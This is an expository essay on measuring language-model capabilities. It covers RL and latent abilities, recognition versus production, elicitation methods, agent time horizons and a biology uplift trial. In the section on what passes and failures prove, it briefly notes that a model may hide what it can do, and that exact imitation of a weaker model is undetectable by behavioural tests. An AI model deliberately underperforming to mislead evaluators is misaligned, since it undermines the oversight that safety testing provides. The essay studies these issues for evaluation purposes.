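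The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability comes from puzzles that the model could not solve at all before training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote programming puzzles in a new notation that no model could have seen. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved nothing, because no attempt earned a reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the dispute unresolved, describes a formal proof of this limit. Sun and colleagues got around it by first rewarding programs that passed some of the checks, then only those that passed them all. For about 450 steps of this second stage, the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the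 puzzles. It then improved suddenly and could eventually solve the whole test set.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning then made the models better at such problems on the first attempt, but didn't increase the number they could solve in 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, however, raised success within 128 attempts on harder problems by up to 42 per cent. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were much too hard. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add most on problems at the edge of what a model can already do, and many problems in standard mathematics tests are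 well within that range.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that after one training run, a 7-billion-parameter model solved some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but no longer solved a larger number that it had solved before. Some of the gains could be luck, since a model with a 1 in 500 chance of success fails 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained the model only on problems it had got wrong in all eight practice attempts. On difficult tests, it then solved more problems within 256 attempts than the original model did.

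With ordinary training, going from 5 to 20 passes through the practice problems raised first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The decline that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from too much practice on problems the model can already solve, and it doesn't rule out new abilities.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) found no such decline in a 1-billion-parameter model. During training, the model's accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and its success within 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, a difference of only three problems out of 128. Probes that detected arithmetic mistakes from the model's activations worked equally well throughout, which suggests that training hadn't changed how the model represents such mistakes.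 That fits the view of Yue and colleagues, but the evidence covers only one small model and one narrow kind of knowledge.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete a chain of 50 steps about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in 13 attempts. None of the steps is new, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

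It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites studies in which models learned to combine skills from pre-training. But in the experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve problems with three to five parts only if it had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, it made no progress, even though it could do each part separately.

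### What prompts, tools and a little training add

Changing the prompt can substantially change a model's score without changing the model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that scores on reasoning tests depended heavily on the quality and length of the worked examples in the prompt. Longer examples generally helped on a standard mathematics benchmark. On harder problems, examples could keep the models from reasoning for long enough, so the developers left them out and took many samples instead. Using one kind of prompt for every test would have underestimated the models on some of them.

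Tools can add even more. In 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo an interface for searching, editing and running code. The model fixed 12.5 per cent of a set of real software problems, compared with 1.3 per cent when it saw some relevant files and had to write the fix in one go. Part of the gain came from information the model didn't have before, such as error messages from its own code. The higher score therefore measures what the model and its tools can do together, which is often what a tester wants to know, because users can give a model tools too.

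Fine-tuning can have a large effect even when it changes very few of a model's weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a few randomly chosen weights out of the millions or billions in a model. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands or tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent of it. A hundred weights can store little of a complicated new skill, so the model probably had much of the ability before fine-tuning.

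Some of what training adds is only better formatting. Chen and colleagues marked a mathematics solution as correct if any of its boxed answers was right. This raised the original model's scores on every benchmark, so some of its apparent errors had come from how it presented its answers.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Further training may reveal an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and a higher score afterwards doesn't show which happened. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can also look the same before training. The difference matters for safety because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more data and computation.

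They propose to measure how much useful information the model takes in from the training examples. Before the model learns from each example, it predicts the answer, and its loss is a measure in bits of how far the prediction was off. The excess description length, or EDL, compares these losses with the final model's average loss on new examples:

EDL = sum over training examples of (loss before learning from the example − final average loss on new examples)

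Suppose a model is guessing at questions with four options, so its loss is 2 bits per question, and after training it has almost no loss on new questions. If one example was enough to get it there, the EDL is about 2 bits. If its loss fell steadily to zero over 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 1,000 bits. The low figure suggests that the model already had the ability, while the high one suggests that it learned the ability in training. If the training answers are random, the EDL is close to zero, because nothing the model memorises helps with new questions.

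*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models and tasks such as arithmetic, reading and science questions. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example could often bring it to a large part of its best performance. Bringing a model without that knowledge to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Controlled experiments confirmed that the difference depended on what the model knew beforehand.

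A low EDL still does not prove that the model already had the ability, because one example may be enough to teach a simple new rule, such as writing every answer backwards. Donoway and colleagues also show that learning the format of the answers causes a quick early gain, separate from any gain in skill. A tester can check for this by training a copy of the model on unrelated questions in the same format. If the copy's score rises just as much, the original model was missing only the format.

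A tester can check whether a model already knew a set of facts by training it on questions about some of them and testing it on the rest, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. Questions about one person can't teach a model what somebody else studied, so if it answers correctly about the other people, it must have known about them already. This doesn't work for skills, which carry over from one case to the next. A model that has practised finding a security flaw in ten programs may find it in an eleventh because the practice taught it how.

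To find out whether training taught a model a skill or brought out one it already had, a tester can give the same training to a second model that certainly lacks the relevant background. If the second model improves as much as the first, the training probably taught the skill. Zhang and colleagues could make such comparisons because they controlled their models' pre-training data. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to a new setting for arithmetic problems when that setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the data, but succeeded when it made up 1 per cent. Testers of large commercial models seldom have such a second model, because training one would be very expensive.

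Psychologists use a similar comparison to study forgotten languages. They teach someone a list that mixes words she knew as a child with words she never knew. If she learns the childhood words faster, she must have kept some memory of them, even if she couldn't recall any at first.

Testers also need to know whether their method would find an ability that a model has. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Elicitation Game* by training models to have hidden abilities, so they knew which abilities the methods should find. Fine-tuning was the best way to bring these abilities out, while worked examples in the prompt were only fairly effective. A model that fails after careful prompting may therefore still have the ability. Fine-tuning is more likely to reveal it, but is also more likely than prompting to teach the ability to a model that lacked it.

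## Whether passing a recognition test shows a latent capability

A recognition test, unlike fine-tuning, can't teach a model the ability in question, because the tester leaves the weights alone and only has the model pick out the right answer. It would be a convenient way to find latent capabilities if models that recognise right answers could usually produce them too, given the right conditions. The comparison with language learners suggests an argument that they can:

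1. When people understand something they can't yet produce, they have real knowledge of it.
2. Language models show a gap of the same kind between recognising and producing.
3. What someone recognises now, they can produce later or with help.
4. So when a model recognises right answers, this is evidence of a latent capability to produce them.

The conclusion follows only if the knowledge in the first premise is enough for production and the gap in the second premise has similar causes in models and people. A tester might show a model 200 pairs of proofs, each with a sound and a faulty proof of the same theorem, and the model might pick the faulty one every time, which luck can't explain. But when asked to prove the same theorems in new sessions, the model might make a mistake in every proof.

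### What understanding shows in people

Comprehension is the best evidence of knowledge when something unrelated to that knowledge prevents production. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives infants as an example. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they watch puppet shows, they look longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well. Similarly, the boy who was physically unable to speak but understood complex grammar already had the knowledge he needed for speech.

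The girl who points to the gazelle among household objects has real knowledge too, but perhaps only that a gazelle is an animal. She would have to learn more to name one at the zoo. Webb's students, who often knew a rare word but couldn't spell it, also had only part of the knowledge they needed to produce it. The first premise is true of all these people if partial knowledge counts as real knowledge. But then the premise doesn't support the conclusion, because partial knowledge may not be enough to produce anything.

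Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a standard measure that can show how much less a recognition test may require. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing, Y, reduces uncertainty about another, X:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. Let X be the right picture and Y the one the child points to. With four equally likely pictures, H(X) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If she is always right, H(X | Y) is 0, so each answer shows 2 bits of knowledge. If she instead always names the animal correctly, choosing from 10,000 equally likely words, each answer shows log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. Picking the faulty proof out of a pair shows only 1 bit.

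A tester can narrow this difference by repeating the recognition test with different options. A child who can pick out the gazelle from any set of animals, including deer and goats, must know nearly everything needed to name it, except how to retrieve the word. Likewise, the 200 pairs of proofs test much more if their mistakes vary. If every faulty proof divides by zero, the model can pass by detecting only that kind of mistake.

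Having information is also different from being able to use it. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but Yetman points out that someone who could only use the map to soak up spilled milk could not find her way with it. Similarly, the model evidently uses the information it has about proofs when it chooses between two of them, but it may have no way of using that information when it writes one. Consistent failure doesn't show that the information is absent, however. A visitor who always lines the map up the wrong way will get lost every time, even though nothing is missing from it.

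### Whether models have the same kind of gap

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, models understand more than they produce, even though they have no mouth to control. Defenders of the analogy can take this as support, because it suggests that the human and model gaps share a cause, which is that a speaker has more options to choose from than a listener.

But shared task structure is enough to explain why models have a gap without showing that they have the knowledge needed for production. The first premise was safest for the boy who couldn't speak, because his difficulty had nothing to do with grammar. Taking away a list of options, however, makes a task require more knowledge, so a system could show a gap whether it knew very little or a great deal.

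A child may also say nothing because she is shy or has no reason to speak. If models have no wish to communicate, this explanation doesn't apply to them, but post-training can have a similar effect by making some replies rarer. This effect would help explain why a model doesn't describe how to pick a lock, but it explains the faulty proofs poorly, because the model does write proofs when asked.

The third difference is that a child's history makes her successes easier to interpret. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, a blog post, reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that when a person does one intellectually demanding thing, others can reasonably assume she can do many related things, but they can't assume this of a machine. Mancoridis and colleagues made a similar point about exams, and Sieker and Zarrieß's finding that judging and speaking are only weakly linked in current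 models supports it.

*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates how a system can score well on a test without having learned the underlying relationship. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first looks up the answer in a table of past observations and is right 83 per cent of the time. The second calculates ½gt², ignoring air resistance, and is right 76 per cent of the time. The first scores higher, but only the second contains the relationship between time and distance. *Machine understanding* distinguishes accounts that define understanding by performance from accounts that define it by what is inside the system. Some philosophers add that the system must have acquired its ability in the right way. A tester who takes this view may refuse to compare a child with a model even if their scores are similar.

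*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends a modest willingness to credit models with mental states such as knowledge. It examines two arguments against doing so. The first is that a model with a general ability should succeed on every task for which that ability is enough, so failure on such a task should lower our confidence that the model has it. The second explains the model's behaviour by its causal history, such as its training, without mentioning a mind. The paper concludes that neither argument is decisive and that both tend to assume their conclusions.

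They reply to the first argument that failures often have other explanations. For instance, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. People also make strange mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's.

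This is a good defence against sceptics who treat one failure as conclusive evidence of ignorance, but it helps less with the faulty proofs. The model's failure to write a sound proof would count against its grasp of proofs only if that grasp were enough to write one, which is what the two sides dispute. Showing that a failure could have other explanations also doesn't provide evidence for any particular one.

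### Whether comprehension predicts later production

Researchers can test the third premise by studying children. *Differences and Similarities in Predictors of Expressive Vocabulary Development* compared typically developing children with children who have Down syndrome. In both groups, receptive vocabulary predicted later growth in expressive vocabulary, as did auditory memory and the home literacy environment. Receptive vocabulary had a larger effect in the children with Down syndrome. In that group, control of the mouth also predicted growth, so some of those children may have known words they had physical trouble saying.

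*Developmental Language Disorder*, a review of early signs of lasting language difficulties, describes a study by Hsu and Iyer with a different result. The study followed children from the age of 15 months. The number of words they said at that age helped predict their risk of a language disorder at three and at four and a half, but the number they understood did not. The two results can both be right, because predicting a disorder is different from predicting vocabulary growth.

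Many children who say little do catch up. Bishop, Holt and colleagues (2012), in *Parental phonological memory contributes to prediction of outcome of late talkers*, followed 24 children who had said unusually few words at 18 months. By age four, seven had a language impairment, two more had low nonverbal ability, and the other 15 had neither. Because Bishop and colleagues selected the children by how much they said, their figures show how often late talkers catch up but don't show whether those who understood more were more likely to catch up.

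Even a strong link between early comprehension and later speech would not show that children have a hidden ability to say the words they understand. A girl who understands "ladder" at 18 months and says it at three has had another year and a half to learn. A good memory and plenty of talk at home would also improve both her comprehension and her speech. The third premise therefore has moderate support as a claim about what children will learn, but much less as a claim about what they can do now.

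A model's weights stay fixed after training, so the closest parallel to a child's development is training itself. In Hu and Frank's tests of one model, results on a less demanding test improved first and results on a more demanding one caught up later, which fits the third premise. But the order would be the same if the harder test just required more learning.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) provides clearer evidence. The researchers trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. At first the models drew something close to one of the familiar kinds. Later in training, their pictures shifted quite suddenly towards the right combination. From about that point, the researchers could get small blue circles by changing the models'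 activations directly, although an ordinary request still failed. With more training, the ordinary request worked as well.

These models had an ability before a prompt could bring it out. Park and colleagues hypothesize that the same may be true of generative models in general, but their experiment involved only two colours and two sizes, which are much simpler than mathematical proofs. They found the hidden ability by intervening inside the models, so the experiment doesn't show that a recognition test would have found it.

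Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar result from 2022, when Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small model learning modular addition, the kind of sum in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The model developed a general method of adding while it still had a store of memorised answers, which interfered with the method on new sums until further training removed them. Here too, evidence from inside the model showed that it had the method even when it often got new sums wrong.

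### What "with help" means

A tester can help a model by giving it more computation or more information, but only extra computation leaves the question unchanged. Millière and Rathkopf give an example of extra computation helping an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one puzzle, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because something was too big, either the jars or the glow sticks. After a few rounds of processing, the model rated "jars" as the more likely answer. After more rounds, it rated "glow sticks" as more likely, which is correct. It got no hint, so it must already have had the information it needed. Because the model was only comparing two answers, the example shows that extra computation can improve recognition, but not whether it can improve production.

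Extra information is harder to interpret. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, proposes separate measures for a task that depends on earlier steps:

natural capability = P(success | no steps supplied)

intrinsic capability = P(success | correct steps supplied)

resilience capability = P(success | wrong steps supplied)

Suppose the tester gives the model the main idea of each proof, and its success rate rises from zero to 70 per cent. The natural capability is zero and the intrinsic capability is 0.7. The model can turn an idea into a proof but can't find the idea. It would be true to say that the model can write proofs with help, but a mathematician who wanted new theorems proved would still have to find the main ideas, which is the hardest part. If the model did nearly as well with a wrong idea as with the right one, it probably wasn't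 relying on the idea it was given.

### What it is to have a capability

Whether the model has a latent capability to write proofs also depends on what "capability" means. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea about human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions in which it would reliably succeed when it "tried". An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task, so "trying" here doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

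To check for this, Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether the output changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer "57" whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model isn't adding, because it would still answer "57" if the first number were 24. Reliability also matters. A program that picked every token at random could in principle write any proof ever published, but we wouldn't say it can do mathematics.

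On this account, spotting faulty proofs and writing sound ones are separate capabilities. The model can spot faulty proofs if its verdict changes when the tester repairs the mistake but not when the tester only rewords the proof. To find out whether it can write sound ones, the tester has to collect attempted proofs under a range of prompts and sampling methods. If all of them fail, the model can't write proofs, however good it is at spotting mistakes. Outlines and refusals don't count as attempts, so a tester who gets only those has to keep looking for a better prompt. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to do something, not whether it would succeed if it tried.

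Harding and Sharadin's check works less well for writing than for arithmetic, because a reworded request might lead to a different but equally good proof, and the model would then seem not to be trying. They accept that the check is too crude for some tasks and that researchers may have to look inside the model instead.

A model can also use recognition to produce correct work, by making many attempts and picking out the good ones. Suppose one in every 500 of the model's proofs were sound. In 1,000 attempts it would write about two sound proofs, and if it never missed a mistake, it could pick them out. If it missed the mistakes in one faulty proof in a hundred, it would accept about ten faulty proofs along with the sound ones. A model that never writes a sound proof gains nothing from this method.

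How often a model must succeed to count as having a capability is partly a matter of choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* separates tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving from those it solves reliably, which leaves many in between. An average can hide whether a model succeeds reliably or only sometimes. Suppose, as in a similar example in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), that a model makes four attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds in 24 of the 40. It may have solved six tasks every time and the other four never, or nine tasks some of the time and none every time. Harding and Sharadin would set the threshold according to what is at stake, since a single success may be worrying if the ability is harmful.

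Firestone would first ask whether the test was fair. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so removing the obstacle confirmed the difference between chimpanzees and children. For the proofs, a tester could remove limits on length, let the model draft before writing a final version, and show it a few examples. Sound proofs would then suggest that the original test had hidden an ability, as with the infants who understood falling, while continued failure would suggest that the model lacked the ability, as with Nim.

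A fair comparison tests people and models under similar conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds by an inflated picture of human ability.

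Millière and Rathkopf would also object to dismissing the model's skill at spotting mistakes just because it worked differently from a mathematician's. On their view, a general method counts as competence even if no person uses it. But a failure may still reflect a lack of ability. They treat a demand as separate from an ability only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of what the tester wants to measure. Keeping the notation consistent over ten pages might be such a demand, but finding the argument is not, because it is most of what writing a proof consists of.

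Researchers sometimes disagree about where this line falls. In letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", language models have matched or beaten the average person. Two researchers found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The team that reported the original result replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf agree with the reply. A sceptic could answer that someone who understands the puzzle should be able to solve it with a new alphabet.

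If a student could mark proofs but not write them, her teacher would probably say that she had learned something useful and had more to learn. The same verdict would be fair to the model. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) describes abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", which suggests looking for the ability in more than one kind of behaviour. If the model can also repair a faulty proof and supply a missing step, it has more of what writing a proof requires than its choices between pairs could show.

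The idea of a hidden capability makes most sense if a capability is something inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts this internal view with defining a capability by the inputs on which a model performs well. On the internal view, a model that contains a circuit for addition can add, even if the circuit is never active. The model in the example might likewise contain an unused circuit for writing proofs. But its success at spotting mistakes would be evidence of that circuit only if the two tasks relied on the same internal mechanisms, and researchers would have to examine those mechanisms to find out.

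### What a pass and a failure can prove

A model that can't tell two cases apart can't be competent at a task that depends on the difference, but one that can tell them apart may still fail at the task. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, shows this by dividing everything a system might receive into classes, with two inputs in the same class if the system can't tell them apart. Its answer depends only on the class. So if s₁ and s₂ are in the same class,

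answer(s₁) = answer(s₂)

and if no answer is correct for both, the system must get at least one of them wrong.

A model that can't tell a program with a security flaw from a repaired version will give both the same review, even though only one has the flaw, so it can't review both competently. But a model that can tell them apart may still be unable to review them. In Mahran's example, a system that merely copies back its input treats every input differently, and therefore tells them all apart, but it can't review a program. Similarly, the probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW" showed that the model's activations distinguished the answers, not that the model could use the distinction to reply.

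The result applies only to a model that can't tell two cases apart, and a failed recognition test doesn't establish that. The model may have misread the question, or may be hiding what it can do. Mahran proves that if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no test of its behaviour can reveal the imitation.

The task must also require the model to make the distinction. Someone who asks for a proof gives the model a theorem, not two proofs to compare. A model that can't tell sound proofs from faulty ones can't mark proofs reliably, but it might still write sound ones by keeping to methods it knows well. Similarly, GPT-5 chose between "the" and "a" perfectly but misjudged some finished sentences.

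A pass can still be evidence without being proof. How strong it is depends on how often models that lack the capability would pass too:

P(capability | pass) = P(pass | capability) × P(capability) / P(pass)

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could write sound proofs under better conditions. Of models with this ability, 95 per cent would pass the recognition test, but so would 60 per cent of models without it, because the mistakes are easy to see. A pass would then raise the probability to only 28 per cent, while a failure would lower it to 3 per cent. With subtler mistakes, perhaps only 10 per cent of models without the ability would pass, and a pass would raise the probability to 70 per cent. But if the model had already failed to prove 200 theorems under a wide range of conditions, the tester might start from 2 per cent, and a pass on the harder test would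 raise the probability to only 16 per cent.

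## What capability evaluations measure and what they could borrow

A tester can draw several conclusions from a capability evaluation, and each needs different evidence. "The model cannot do this" means it fails under every condition the tester can reasonably arrange, including good prompts, tools and many attempts. "The model can do it with effort" means it succeeds under some of those conditions, perhaps only once in a hundred attempts. "The model reliably does it" means it succeeds nearly every time someone asks in the ordinary way. A model that finds a security flaw in one review out of 50 disproves the first claim and supports the second, but it is too unreliable to review programs alone.

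### What each kind of test can support

| Evaluation | What has to be recognised | What the model produces | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | The right option | A letter, perhaps after some reasoning | It can tell the right answer from these wrong ones |
| Free-response test | Nothing beyond the question | The answer | It can do it with effort, or reliably if nearly every attempt succeeds |
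| Agent task | The results of its own actions | A long series of actions | It can do it with these tools and this budget |
| Trial of help given to people | Good advice, which the person has to tell from bad | Advice | People like these do better with the model |

A multiple-choice score doesn't directly support any of the three claims about finding an answer unaided. If a model scores no better than guessing, even after the tester has tried good prompts and let it reason, that is some evidence that it can't do related tasks either. The evidence isn't conclusive, because models sometimes write an answer that they fail to pick from a list. Some exams have both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so their overall scores mix recognising with producing. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level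 academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

Failure on an agent task is weak evidence that a model can't do the task, because the test may have stopped too early. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents increasing numbers of tokens to work with. Agents solved about 8 per cent of a set of short cybersecurity tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising when the tokens run out as a lower bound.

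A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit. On HealthBench, a test made up of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test's rules can also flatten the curve. For instance, an agent that can't run its code may gain little from more time to correct it.

Many agent evaluations report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes with a given probability. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, uses a probability of 50 per cent, so an agent with a two-hour horizon fails half of two-hour tasks. AISI uses 80 per cent for its cybersecurity tasks. It found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

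Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR testers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

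### Right once and right every time

The difference between "can" and "reliably does" shows up even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

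The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. They scored 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The 100 per cent is strong evidence that these models can answer such questions, but the 85.8 per cent is a better guide for someone who plans to use one without checking its work.

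Models can also compare very differently on the two kinds of score. Among 12 models, scores ranged only from 98.5 to 100 per cent when one success was enough, but from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent when the models had to be consistent.

Random slips alone would produce a drop like this. A model with a 97 per cent chance of getting each answer right will get four in a row right 89 per cent of the time, and 16 in a row only 61 per cent of the time. A low consistency score therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, though it does mean that a long job made of easy steps will often go wrong somewhere.

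Kelly and colleagues included an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions in general. A test made up of words that children mispronounce would likewise give a poor idea of how well children speak.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. That makes sense if the model has misread the picture, because more reasoning can't recover the missing information. In the terms used for children, most of the wrong answers are failures of comprehension, although the test asks for a written answer.

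### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. The format makes lucky guesses rare, so this is good evidence that o3 could recognise sound laboratory advice better than most experts.

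In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models of the same generation helped beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

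The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success on all three middle tasks, which model the central steps in making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the group without AI (6.6 per cent) succeeded on all three.

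The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Success was common in the cell-growing task, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

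More detailed scoring showed more of a difference. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for every step except the final one of assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group completed it. A test that records only whether someone finished gives no credit for partial progress, much as a vocabulary test that requires correct spelling gives no credit for writing "cliif" for "cliff".

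The contrast with the written test may arise partly because, in the trial, the model produced advice and a beginner had to recognise whether it was any good. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models also made mistakes in producing advice, often giving the wrong sequences and materials when participants asked for help with assembling DNA. A test in which the model picks true statements from a list could easily miss that weakness.

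Other obstacles had little to do with the information the models could provide. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But using the models better may not have been enough, since people who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

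A beginner's clumsiness in the lab is a task demand when the aim is to test the model's knowledge of biology, but it is part of what a government needs to measure if it wants to know whether untrained people could make a virus with the model's help. The written test and the trial therefore measure different things, and the difference between their results doesn't measure any single gap. A second trial, in which trained technicians followed the models' instructions, would help distinguish bad advice from good advice that beginners couldn't carry out.

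The trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not reliably enable beginners to complete this work, but not the broader claim that models cannot do so. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case, because newer models, better tools and more experienced users could change it.

### What current guidance requires

METR (2024) offers the most detailed public advice on how to treat a failure. Its guidelines tell testers to give the model good tools and basic training, improve its performance on practice tasks, and then run the real test. They then have to sort the remaining failures:

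| Failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Choose either treatment, because a fix might cause failures on other tasks |

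This is close to the distinction between task demands and ability. It also requires judgement, and METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". For example, counting refusals as successes assumes that the model would have succeeded if it hadn't refused. That may be true of a simple task but is doubtful for a hard one, so rerunning the task is safer.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how its staff test ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Each experiment needs a baseline for comparison, a pilot study and a check that test answers haven't leaked into the materials. Staff also record which methods didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. More recently, AISI has begun testing models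 at several token budgets and looking for the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens don't let a model complete harder tasks.

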